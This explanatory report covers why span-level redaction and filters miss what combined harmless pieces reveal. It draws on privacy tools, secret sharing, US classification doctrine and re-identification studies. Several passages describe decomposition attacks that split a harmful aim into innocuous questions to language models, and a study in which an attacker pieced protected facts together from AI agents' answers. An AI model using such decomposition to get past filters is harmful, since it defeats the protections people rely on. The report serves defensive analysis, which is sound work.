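# Why span-level redaction and filtering fail when harmless pieces of information are combined

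## What span-level redaction and filtering are, and how harmless pieces add up

Redaction means removing or masking chosen parts of a text before releasing it. For example, a hospital that shares case notes blacks out the patients' names, and a ministry that answers a records request deletes the paragraph about an informant. Filtering software checks each message, record or web page in a stream of text and blocks those that break a rule. Both redaction and filtering usually work on one span at a time. A span is a stretch of text that a person or a program judges as one unit. It can be as short as a name or as long as a whole prompt (what a user types to a language model) or the model's whole answer. A span-level filter is a rule or classifier that judges each span without considering the other spans or outside knowledge.

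Organisations use this kind of protection when they redact documents before publishing or sharing them. Agencies that let outsiders query a database of personal records check each answer before releasing it. Language model developers delete private or dangerous passages from the training text. Once a model is deployed, an input filter checks what users send and an output filter checks the model's replies.

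### What span-level tools catch

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a small, freely downloadable model from OpenAI. The model labels every token (a word or part of a word) either as background or as part of one of eight categories: names of private persons, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, personal dates such as a date of birth, account numbers, and "secrets", meaning passwords, access keys and other credentials. A decoder then joins neighbouring labels into spans, and the surrounding software masks or deletes them. Privacy Filter uses nearby words to choose a label, so it takes in more context than a span-level filter in the strict sense. But it still checks only whether each span belongs to a listed category, not what the remaining spans reveal together.

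Scores on that task are high. On a large synthetic benchmark in several languages, Privacy Filter found 98% of the tokens that carried personal data (its recall), and 94% of the tokens it flagged did carry personal data (its precision). On credentials left in computer code, its recall was 96.5% but its precision was only 75%, so a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not credentials.

Simpler tools can do well too. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs on the task of turning résumés into profiles with a language model. Fixed text patterns caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name the designers had not listed in advance. Presidio, an older open-source tool from Microsoft, caught all of it, as did two hybrids. The faster hybrid lengthened the call to the language model by only 0.15%.

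Most of the details caught this way are direct identifiers, which name a person by themselves, such as a full name or a passport number. The method works well on them because they look much the same wherever they occur. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) are sceptical of text sanitization in general but accept it for private information that is well defined, static and independent of context.

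Redaction tools score lower on messier text. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines software that hides race-related details from prosecutors while they decide whether to charge someone. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the sampled cases, and Presidio did so in 71.3%. Part of the gap between these figures and the benchmark scores arises because these figures count whole cases, while most benchmarks count individual spans. A tool that catches each name with probability 0.98, independently of the others, will catch every name in a 50-name file only about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). *LeakageBench* (2026), a test set of document images, therefore adds a measure of what leaks from the document as a whole.

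All of these are detection errors, and a better detector would reduce them. But even a detector with perfect recall would not prevent aggregation, which is combining pieces of information to reveal something that no single piece reveals.

### Three ways in which pieces combine

Harmless pieces of information can combine within one text. These are usually quasi-identifiers, details such as an age, postcode or occupation that many people share but that help to single out one person when combined. The line between quasi-identifiers and direct identifiers is not fixed. A date of birth is normally a quasi-identifier, but *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can identify someone directly in a small enough group. How much a detail identifies someone depends on how many other people share it, which cannot be determined from the detail alone.

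The same difficulty arises in ordinary prose, without any list of attributes. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob replies with a question about custody of her children. Deleting Alice's message leaves Bob's reply, and a reader who knows why people ask about custody can infer the divorce from it. Detecting even a plain number can depend on the surrounding text. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter detected 92% of phone numbers that followed an explanatory phrase and 32% of those with no phrase. They also tested texts that introduced a code word for, say, an account number and gave the number itself much later. Recall fell as the distance between them grew.

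Pieces can also combine across several releases or answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its 2023 guide to de-identifying government data. A school publishes the number of pupils at each reading level in ranges of ten, to hide exact counts. On 1 October it reports 30–39 pupils below grade level, 50–59 at grade level and 20–29 above. One new pupil enrols on 15 October. On 1 November the first two ranges are unchanged and the third has become 30–39. Either table alone would have passed review, but if nothing else changed, the two together reveal that the new pupil reads above grade level and that the number of pupils above grade level rose from exactly 29 to 30.

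The same thing can happen when the releases are answers from software. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) study groups of AI agents, programs built on language models, that each hold one table of an organisation's data. In their example, one agent's table links customer numbers to names, another's lists what each customer number bought, and a third's contains insurance claims. An outsider who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit and has no diagnosed heart condition. The outsider would likely infer that John is worried about his heart and has not told any insurer.

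The remaining way to combine harmless pieces is to join the released text with auxiliary information, which is whatever a reader knows or can look up elsewhere. NIST describes a table of medical test results from which a hospital has deleted names and patient numbers but not rooms and times. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can join the two and put a name to each result. Re-identification means linking a record or text to the person it concerns after the names have been removed, and researchers have been doing it to published datasets since the 1990s. Because the publisher cannot know whether a suitable second list exists, NIST recommends against calling such data "anonymized".

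Actual cases mix these routes. A neighbour who knows which child joined the school in October can combine that auxiliary information with the two tables, turning a statistic about an unnamed newcomer into a fact about a particular child. Patil and colleagues write the general case as *s\** = *g*(*S*), where *s\** is the protected fact, *S* is everything the questioner has (prior knowledge plus all questions and answers so far), and *g* is whatever reasoning derives the fact from *S*. A span-level filter checks only the current span, which may be a small part of *S*.

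### What there is to lose

The most studied harm is to a person, who can lose either anonymity or the privacy of some attribute. Either loss can happen without the other. For example, the school tables disclose a pupil's reading level without anyone having to match the pupil to a record.

Combining harmless pieces of information can expose an institution's secrets, such as a plan, a capability or a source. US law treats this risk in parallel with the risk to privacy. The Evidence Act of 2018, which NIST quotes, tells agencies to consider that a dataset may be harmless "in isolation" but pose a privacy or security risk when combined with other available information. Under NIST's definition of *data aggregation*, taken from the government's glossary for national security systems, the combined information may likewise be classified or benefit an adversary. In court, this argument is called mosaic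 theory.

The third thing at stake is hazardous know-how, for example about weapons. With language models, the worry is decomposition, which means splitting one aim into several questions that each look harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that safety tests which judge one answer at a time miss what several permitted answers reveal together. Unlike the other two, know-how consists mostly of general facts with ordinary uses, so withholding every piece that might contribute would block a great many students and engineers.

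### The two-share example

A cryptographic technique called secret sharing shows exactly how badly a span-level test can fail. Ribeiro's *Secret sharing* gives the smallest case. The secret *s* is a single bit, 0 or 1, which might record whether a company is about to be sold. A fair coin toss gives a random bit *r*. Share A is *r*, and share B is *r* XOR *s*, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. The possible values of *r* and *s* give four cases.

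| Secret *s* | Coin *r* | Share A = *r* | Share B = *r* XOR *s* | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals the first, so anyone with both shares can recover the secret exactly. Whether *s* is 0 or 1, share B is 0 in one of the two equally likely rows and 1 in the other. B is therefore a fair coin flip whatever the secret is, and so is A. A reader who thought the sale 30% likely before seeing one share should still think it 30% likely afterwards. If leakage means how much the released information raises a reader's belief in the protected answer, neither share leaks anything on its own, but together they leak the whole secret.

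So no test of single pieces can help, however clever. Suppose a filter gives each piece a danger score and blocks any piece above some threshold. Say it blocks a 0 with probability *p* and a 1 with probability *q*. It then blocks either share with probability (*p* + *q*)/2, whether *s* is 0 or 1. *Lecture Notes on Secret Sharing* (Malkin, 2016) uses this property to define security, requiring that any algorithm run on too few shares give each output with the same probability for every possible secret. A single share is also indistinguishable from a random bit unrelated to any secret, so the filter can block shares only at the rate at which it blocks random bits in general.

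Malkin proves that the construction works for strings of bits of any length, so a password can be split into two strings that each look random. A credential detector might well flag these strings, since passwords and keys often look random too. But it would flag any other random string as readily, and de Bourcy and colleagues list harmless random-looking strings among the things their tool wrongly redacts.

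A filter that examined every pair of pieces would catch a secret split into two shares but miss one split into three. A secret can be split into *n* shares by making *n* − 1 of them random and choosing the last so that all of them XOR to the secret. Any *n* − 1 shares together are still random noise. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a more general scheme, in which any *k* of *n* pieces give the secret while *k* − 1 leave it "completely undetermined".

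So a set of pieces can be sensitive even when no single piece is, and a filter that scores each piece separately may then miss it at any threshold. In the two-share case, withholding either share protects the secret completely, but the redactor has to consider both shares together to know that one must be withheld. In Shamir's scheme, with five pieces of which any three suffice, the publisher has to withhold three. Ordinary text is often redundant in a similar way. Alice's divorce, for example, shows in her own message, in Bob's reply, and in whatever Bob then tells Charlie.

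### How far the example carries

The proof shows that total failure is possible, but not how often real information behaves like this. Exact cases are probably rare, because someone has to construct the shares deliberately by flipping a coin. Facts about people and institutions mostly reveal a little individually, which gives a span-level filter some signal to detect.

A filter that checks each detail separately can miss what the details reveal together. Suppose a text describes an unnamed employee at a firm of 1,024 people, and each detail halves the number of people it could describe. One detail leaves 512 candidates, which most reviewers would call harmless, but ten details leave only one. A filter that allows details this informative would pass all ten, while a stricter one would have to delete nearly everything that distinguishes one employee from another. Real details also overlap,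 as age and seniority do, so they usually narrow the candidates more slowly, at a rate that has to be measured.

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive target and some with a benign one, in which no single agent held enough information to reveal the answer. When the defending agents only reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker obtained the protected fact in over 60% of the sensitive scenarios, even though each individual answer was innocuous. But the researchers had split the facts so that the pieces would fit together, and they gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask. The rate is therefore close to an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from those tables, and it can't be used to estimate how often an organisation's real records would fit together this way.

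## Defining what must be protected when unclassified facts combine

Patil and colleagues could measure how often their attacker succeeded because they had written down the protected fact before anyone asked a question. Redactors often write down only a list of things to look for, such as names, account numbers or a project's code word, and not the secret they are trying to protect. For example, a company that wants to hide its coming sale might block the words "merger" and "buyer". A reviewer with only that list would have no reason to flag a banker's entry in the visitor log or a sudden pause in recruitment. If the company also wrote down that "no outsider should be able to tell that the company is for sale", the reviewer could compare each document with that statement and consider what an outsider would conclude.

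US officials who classify national security information have dealt with this problem since at least the 1950s. They still disagree about whether to protect the collection of harmless items or one item in it.

They share the premise that classification depends on damage. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed officials to classify information only if they could identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level rises with the severity of that damage, from "Confidential" for damage to "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and officials must leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. Because damage comes from what an adversary learns,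 a damage-based standard already implies protecting conclusions rather than particular words.

### The origin of mosaic theory

Mosaic theory, the argument that an adversary could combine harmless items into a secret, took shape in two appeals court decisions of the 1970s. The earlier one involved Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee who had signed a secrecy agreement and later proposed a magazine article. According to the CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*, the agency won an injunction to enforce the agreement. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the decision in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), and the Supreme Court declined to review it. The appeals judges wrote that the significance of one item may depend on knowing many others: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a former uranium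 enrichment site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, quotes the passage in the chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information*.

In *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*, a 1975 sequel, the Fourth Circuit explained that it had upheld the injunction because of the secrecy agreement, not because of its remark about trivial items. The sequel concerned Marchetti's book, which the government redacted passage by passage. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first ordered 339 deletions, and the CIA cut this to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers. These counts don't show what a well-informed reader could still work out from the remaining text.

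In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit compared foreign intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which analysts fit together thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces until they can see how the hidden whole must work. People and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War had sued officials of the National Security Agency, the CIA and other agencies, along with three communications companies. The appeal concerned the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security.

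Both passages describe a capable reader, but neither helps an official decide which piece to withhold. An agency could cite them to withhold almost anything, so the theory is open to abuse unless courts review the claims closely.

### The compilation rule

Executive Order 13526 is more specific. In classification rules, a compilation is a collection of items that are individually unclassified. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify one if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions:

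1. The association or relationship itself meets the order's standards for classification, including the damage test.
2. The individual items do not already reveal it.

An official who applies the rule properly therefore has to state what the combined items reveal, not just that they are sensitive together. For example, it would be enough to state that certain delivery dates and a unit's training schedule together show when the unit will deploy, provided that neither document gives the deployment date and that disclosing it would cause damage. The pair of shares in the two-share example would also qualify if disclosing the secret bit would cause enough damage.

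The rule is older than the 2009 order. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, found the same wording in the previous order. It also reported that the US Navy told its classifiers in 2008 to consider compilation more often because of the large volume of data on Navy networks. The Federation called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it is more subjective than ordinary classification.

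Executive Order 13526 was still in force in late 2026. In an August post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the federal government, named the order as the source of the current rules. In early December, ISOO listed no notice replacing the order and still listed a 2017 notice on compilation. According to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, that notice covers when a compilation needs a new classification decision and who must make it. A notice on artificial intelligence from ISOO (2026) applies the order to AI systems and bars staff from entering classified information into systems outside their agency's control, but it contains no guidance on unclassified items that an AI system might combine.

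### The keystone principle

Quist thinks that officials who classify a compilation are usually correcting an earlier mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) starts from a US Department of Energy rule that officials must not divide classified nuclear information so finely that every component is unclassified. Under this rule, which Quist calls the keystone principle, context counts as a component. If a secret photograph is cut into puzzle pieces, at least one key piece must stay secret so that nobody can rebuild the picture from the others.

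A second rule follows from it. If every component of a compilation is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance, the compilation should be unclassified too. The Atomic Energy Commission, which preceded the Department of Energy, took this position in 1958 when it told its staff that if an area of information is classified, some of the data that make it up must be classified as well.

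Quist's main argument is that classifying the government's own compilation of unclassified items protects nothing, because an adversary who can obtain every item can also compile them. Classifying it also costs money and makes people take classification less seriously. For example, the Department of Defense sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed research trends. Quist argues that if the trends were secret, the department should have classified enough of the titles to hide them.

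The two approaches give different results for a secret split into two shares. Under the compilation rule, an official can classify the page that shows both shares and leave each share unclassified elsewhere, so anyone who obtains the shares separately can recover the secret. Under the keystone principle, the official must protect one of the shares wherever it appears, which prevents this. Either share works equally well as the key piece, so someone has to pick one, record the choice and make sure every office follows it.

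The key piece can also be something the compiler adds, such as the order of the items. Quist discusses a 1978 case in which a requester sought the titles of the National Security Council's study and decision memoranda since January 1969. The council refused to release even the unclassified titles, arguing that a foreign analyst could learn from the complete list which issues worried the government and how it reacted to events. A federal district court agreed. But the list gave the titles in date order, and the court left the requester free to seek one in scrambled order. Quist reads the case as one where the compiler had added substance through the dates and the sequence. If so, removing the sequence might have protected much of the secret while leaving every unclassified title readable.

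### Whether harmless items can add up to harm

Quist also supports the keystone principle with arithmetic. Suppose that releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item does 0 by definition, so the total for any number of them is also 0, and a compilation of unclassified items should therefore stay unclassified.

The two-share example shows why this fails. Let *D*(*X*) be the damage from releasing a set of items *X*, and suppose revealing the secret bit does 100 units of damage. Each share alone is random noise, so *D*({A}) = *D*({B}) = 0. The two shares together reveal the bit, so *D*({A, B}) = 100. Adding the separate scores gives 0 because all of the damage comes from combining the shares.

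The addition works if officials score each item by the damage it adds to what is already public:

*D*({A, B}) = *D*({A}) + [*D*({A, B}) − *D*({A})] = 0 + 100.

Whichever of A and B the government releases first, the other then scores 100. A harmless share can therefore become the key piece without any change to the share. The keystone principle still holds as an instruction to withhold one share, but the zero-damage argument doesn't support it, because an official who scored each share on its own would release both.

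Quist recognised that the total damage from releasing several items does not always equal the sum of the damage from each. A list of 100 access codes to one computer system, for example, does little more damage than a single code. Quist also pointed out that the argument can fail when officials weigh risks against benefits. Suppose that each of ten items carries a risk of 1, and that releasing one or all of them brings the same benefit of 3. Each item passes a separate review because 3 exceeds 1, but releasing all ten carries a total risk of 10 for the same benefit of 3.

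Using the same scale, Quist considered raising the classification level of large collections, so that 100 different Confidential items would together count as Secret. These items would be hard to track. One report might contain 60 of them and another might contain 50. An employee cleared only for Confidential nuclear data could properly read either report, but would hold Secret information after reading both. Quist expected such cases to be frequent and doubted that agencies could use the rule widely.

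### Marking one paragraph at a time

Most US classified documents show the results of a span-level review on the page, through a system called portion marking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, the writer puts a symbol before each portion: (TS), (S) or (C) for the three classified levels and (U) for unclassified. A portion is ordinarily a paragraph, but titles, tables and bullet points count too. Each symbol must reflect the classification of that portion alone. For example, the mark on a web link depends only on the link's text, even if the page it leads to is highly classified.

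A document normally takes the highest classification of any of its portions, but a compilation can be marked Secret on the cover even if every paragraph is marked (U). The writer must then include clear instructions on when the portions form a classified compilation and when they do not. Without those instructions, a colleague could copy all the (U) paragraphs into an open report while following the marking on each one.

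When Quist wrote, the Department of Energy did not mark individual paragraphs in documents containing Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, partly because its officials judged each paragraph's classification in light of the others. Quist suspects that the Department of Defense needed to classify compilations in part because it did mark paragraphs. Its reviewers could miss a connection between two paragraphs, notice it once the material was together, and then have to classify the whole document. Quist admits this account is oversimplified.

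Portion marks do let other writers reuse the unclassified parts of a document. If an agency has a waiver from portion marking, its documents must carry a warning not to use them as a source for classifying new documents. These waivers are temporary, and administrative burden alone ordinarily does not justify one.

Quist argues that instead of judging a paragraph alone, officials should assume that anyone who receives the information is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information the government has already released as unclassified. Quist cites the passage from *Marchetti* about trivial items to support this, so the keystone principle and mosaic theory share this assumption about the reader. They differ in that Quist then wants the official to find the particular items that would let this reader reach the secret.

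Assuming that the reader already has everything released earlier also helps officials protect a secret that is split into shares. An official who reviews share B after the release of share A can see that B would complete the secret. But the official needs an accurate record of past releases, and if two offices each release a share on the same day, both shares would pass the test.

### The missile-silo puzzle

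Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is then unclear whether a list of 23 locations, or of 498, would be classified. Quist takes this hypothetical case from a 1982 article by E. Smith, who left the question unanswered. Agencies faced the same difficulty in practice. Some guides for communications-security equipment treated a single inventory report as unclassified but a "substantially complete" list as classified. Quist wonders whether "substantially complete" means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99% of the items. Employees authorised only to apply the guide had to choose the number themselves, which amounted to a new classification decision they had no authority to make.

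The silo puzzle has no answer until someone states what an adversary must not learn. Three possible secrets lead to three different limits.

| What must stay secret | If 23 locations are public | If 498 locations are public |
|---|---|---|
| The location of one particular silo | Protected, if the 23 do not include it or give a clue to it | Protected on the same terms, though clues are more likely |
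| A layout pattern that would help a reader find the rest | Possibly revealed already | Almost certainly revealed |
| At least 50 locations, so that an attacker cannot target every silo | Protected, with 477 still hidden | Lost, with only 2 still hidden |

Whether a release is safe depends much more on which secret the government wants to protect than on the percentage of locations released. If it wants to keep 50 silos hidden, it can release up to 450 locations. But if the silos stand on a regular grid, even 23 may be too many.

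The puzzle also depends on what "one location is unclassified" means. If the government may release any one location but no more, the rule is consistent, but someone must keep count of releases. If it may instead release each location on request, 500 requests produce the whole list, so classifying the list doesn't protect it.

In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission gave its staff a rule for facts that reveal a secret when combined. Its example was production and shipping records that each show only a minor quantity of material but together could reveal a significant total. The commission told staff to classify enough of these records that too few would remain unclassified to reveal the total. If any *k* of *n* records reveal the secret, staff must withhold at least *n* − *k* + 1. For example, if any 451 of 500 silo locations reveal a secret, staff must withhold at least 50.

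Two shipping records can look exactly alike even though one is classified and the other is not, because the commission needed to withhold some records and it did not matter which. A filter that reads only the text of a record could not reproduce that decision without a list of the withheld records.

### Asking for the items one at a time

Two court cases tested what happens when the public requests a whole collection whose parts the government has treated as unclassified. Quist, who argues against classifying such collections, describes both.

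In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter used the Freedom of Information Act to request four readiness-related ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units, or 672 numbers in all. An Army regulation expressly described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The Army replied that the regulation referred to the raw data behind the ratings, and that the full set was a classified compilation anyway. The district court ordered the Army to release the ratings, pointing out that different people could get around the compilation problem by requesting the units one by one. The Army had argued in an affidavit that its staff would have noticed such an attempt very early and refused to supply the ratings, but this did not persuade the court.

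The appeals court reversed the decision. It gave great weight to the Army's reading of its own regulation and to statements from three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified. It also accepted that combining the ratings made them more sensitive. Quist finds that last point unconvincing. The generals were concerned that a reader could determine the Army's combat potential, but a reader would deduce this from the ratings alone.

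The Army won in court, but the district court's objection still holds wherever the individual items really are available. If 168 people each request one unit's ratings and every clerk checks only the request at hand, all 168 requests pass. In its affidavit, the Army relied on staff noticing the pattern across requests. Immediately after first refusing the reporter, the Army also changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, which moved the protection from the collection to the individual pieces, as the keystone principle requires.

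*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned the department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed its research reports. In a 1976 case, a court had ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries in the bulletins' indexes, and the department then released the indexes in full. In the later case, a district court held that the department had properly classified the bulletins as compilations. The appeals court accepted that a compilation can be classified even when its individual entries are not, but it sent the case back for more fact-finding, including on whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public libraries.

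If the library catalogue contained the same entries as the bulletins, an adversary could find the research trends there, and classifying the bulletins would protect little. If the catalogue lacked the entries that revealed the trends, classification might still work. By the time the case returned to the district court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out certain information. The plaintiff argued that the department could edit the old bulletins in the same way, but the court denied the request. Still, the replacement suggests that the department had found particular details it could remove while publishing the rest.

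### What a filter designer can use

The designer of a filter can start with a written statement of the protected conclusion, as section 1.7(e) does, and then list the routes to it. A route is a set of items that together let Quist's expert reader reach the conclusion. The designer then looks for the item, or the set of items, whose removal blocks every route with the least loss.

Suppose a reader could infer that the company is for sale by combining the board's calendar with the visitor log, a legal invoice or the notice pausing recruitment. All three routes depend on the calendar, even though it may look like the most ordinary of the four documents. Suppose also that withholding the calendar would cause staff 3 hours of inconvenience, and withholding each of the other documents would cause 2. The calendar is then the key piece, because withholding it blocks every route with 3 hours of inconvenience,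 whereas withholding the other three documents would cause 6.

Suppose someone notices that the visitor log and the invoice reveal the sale without the calendar. No single document is now in all four routes. The solution that takes the least time, at 5 hours, is to withhold the calendar and either the log or the invoice. A span-level filter can enforce this decision because it only has to recognise the chosen documents. But it cannot choose them, and the choice may fail to protect the sale if the list of routes is incomplete.

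The list is itself sensitive, because it shows an adversary which items to collect. Quist could not cite the Department of Energy guides that contained the keystone rule, because all of them were classified or restricted to official use. Executive Order 13526 likewise lets officials leave some explanatory markings off a document when they would reveal additional classified information. A filter designer who publishes a detailed list of blocked combinations takes the same risk.

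Sometimes there is no key piece. The routes to the conclusion may have no item in common, as in Shamir's scheme, or each item may contribute a little, with no clear point at which the reader reaches the conclusion. In the earlier example of the firm with 1,024 employees, withholding any one of the ten details leaves only two candidates, and the publisher must withhold five to leave 32. In these cases, the designer has to limit how much the reader may learn in total.

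In other cases a key piece exists, but withholding it would do too much harm. This problem is common with the general facts behind hazardous know-how. The executive order forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

A designer can do least about a route that consists entirely of information other people hold or have already published. Removing an item from the company's files does not remove the copy in a public library. The designer therefore has to find out what a reader could already obtain before judging whether withholding anything would help.

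## Estimating what a reader can add from outside sources

Quist's advice to assume that the reader knows everything the government has released is too narrow for personal data. Much of the auxiliary information that identifies people comes from other sources, such as voter lists, professional profiles, film reviews and a neighbour's memory. No publisher can list it all, so researchers have started by counting how many people fit a given set of details.

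### How many people share a postal area, a sex and a birth date

The United States has about 340 million residents and roughly 33,000 ZIP codes. With 2 sexes and about 28,000 possible birth dates, there are 33,000 × 2 × 28,000, or 1.85 billion, combinations, which is 0.18 residents per combination. If residents were spread across the combinations at random, each would have a chance of *e* to the power of −0.18, or about 83%, of being the only one in their combination.

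Counting in bits shows why three such ordinary details are enough. Each bit halves the number of candidates, as each detail did in the firm of 1,024 employees. Singling out one person among 340 million takes 28.3 bits. The postal area supplies up to 15.0 bits, the birth date 14.8 and the sex 1, for a total of up to 30.8.

The inputs are realistic. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, counted 33,233 postal areas in the 2000 census. The 28,000 birth dates cover just under 77 years, close to the 76-year lifespan in Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. In a magazine column, Hayes (2014) used rounder numbers (300 million people, 30,000 areas and a full century of birth dates) and got 87%. The calculation above also gives 87% with a century of birth dates, so reasonable changes to the inputs change the answer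 by only a few percentage points.

The assumption of an even spread matters much more. If 31,000 residents are split evenly among three postal areas, about 83% of them have a combination no one else shares. If one area has 30,000 residents and the others have 500 each, that is true of almost everyone in the small areas but only 59% of people in the large one. The overall figure drops to 60% because most people live in the large area.

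### Why the published figures are 87% and 63%

The best-known estimate in this field comes from Sweeney's paper, which found that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were probably unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth in the 1990 census. Golle repeated the calculation but found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

Golle had too little detail about how Sweeney collected and analysed the data to explain the gap, but speculated that the 1990 census tables contributed to it because they gave only coarse age figures by ZIP code. Sweeney's counting rule looks like a more important cause. Sweeney divided each ZIP code's residents into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. The band from 19 to 24, for example, has 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. Sweeney counted all of a ZIP code's residents in that band as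 likely to be unique if there were no more than 4,380 of them, and none of them otherwise.

But people can share a combination even when there are more combinations than people. In a group of 23, for example, two people are more likely than not to share a birthday. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them are unique, while Sweeney's rule counts all 4,000 as unique. The rule can also undercount, since it counts nobody in a band of 4,400 as unique, when about 37% would be. Most Americans lived in areas below the threshold, however, so the rule probably overcounts overall.

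Golle instead used the number of people of each sex and year of age in each area to calculate how many would have a birthday that no one else in their group shared. If *n* people share an area, a sex and a birth year, the expected number with a unique birthday is *n* × (364/365)^(*n* − 1). This method accounts for differences in population across areas and ages and for people sharing birthdays by chance, so 63% is the better estimate for 2000.

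Golle also calculated how much protection a publisher gains by making details vaguer. The table gives the share of the population that each combination singles out when sex is also known.

| Birth information released | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Deleting the day and month of birth protects people more than replacing the ZIP code with the county. People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. County, sex and full birth date single out 14.8% of people, but they leave 43.6% in a group of five or fewer. The groups sharing these details are largest for people around 20 in university towns and shrink quickly after age 50, when medical records tend to grow.

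### Long records of small facts

A publisher can coarsen three columns of a table, but coarsening the data is much harder when each record contains hundreds of small facts and a different handful of them would identify each person.

In October 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed names and left only the films, star ratings and dates. Netflix assured contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find their records in the data, because the release was a small sample and contained deliberate errors.

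Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, simulated a reader who knows a few of a subscriber's film ratings. Their program compares those ratings with every record and adds up the matches. It weights each match by 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 50 raters counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. The program returns the top-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match.

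A reader who knew eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For most of the other 32%, the reader needed about 3 more bits of information, which means roughly eight candidates remained. The deliberate errors hardly mattered. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records and found 1 altered rating out of 306 in one and at most 5 out of 229 in the other.

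All of those percentages come from simulated readers. For a real test, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, a site where people post reviews, often under their own names. They linked two of them to Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidate, but could not confirm either match. They called this a proof of concept that does not show how many people a reader could identify this way. One of the two records suggested its owner's politics and religious views, which the public reviews had not revealed.

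Each rating in the Netflix file would have passed a span-level review on its own. Netflix also could not have separated quasi-identifiers from harmless columns, because any rating a reader already knows can help identify the subscriber.

Records of movement are even more distinctive. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. The figure varies with the data, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% for frequent callers in Shenzhen, China.

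Critics objected that records look unique mainly because the datasets are small. El Emam, a Canadian health-data researcher, estimated that only about 1% of people would remain unique among roughly 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested the method behind that estimate on records of a million people. From a sample of 200,000, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method underestimates uniqueness because it assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

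Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. That number depends on their model, but they also proved a lower limit of 22% under weaker assumptions. By either figure, a dataset that large would not hide everyone in it.

Netflix used the other common defence, which is that when a release covers only a sample, a reader who finds one matching record can't rule out another match among the people left out. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) addressed this with a statistical model that learns from an incomplete dataset how personal details vary together, then estimates the chance that a given match is unique in the whole population. They concluded that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. With fewer details, a match is far less certain. They put a simple version of the model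 online, and according to ExpressVPN's *Anonymized demographic data can still be used to identify you*, it gave a 54% chance for a US man born on 12 November 1990 and living in ZIP code 02139. The 99.98% figure applies only if the reader already knows all 15 details about the target and has them right.

### Being unique and being identified

A description can fit only one person without any reader knowing who that person is. To identify them, a reader also needs an accurate and reasonably complete source that links the same details to a name.

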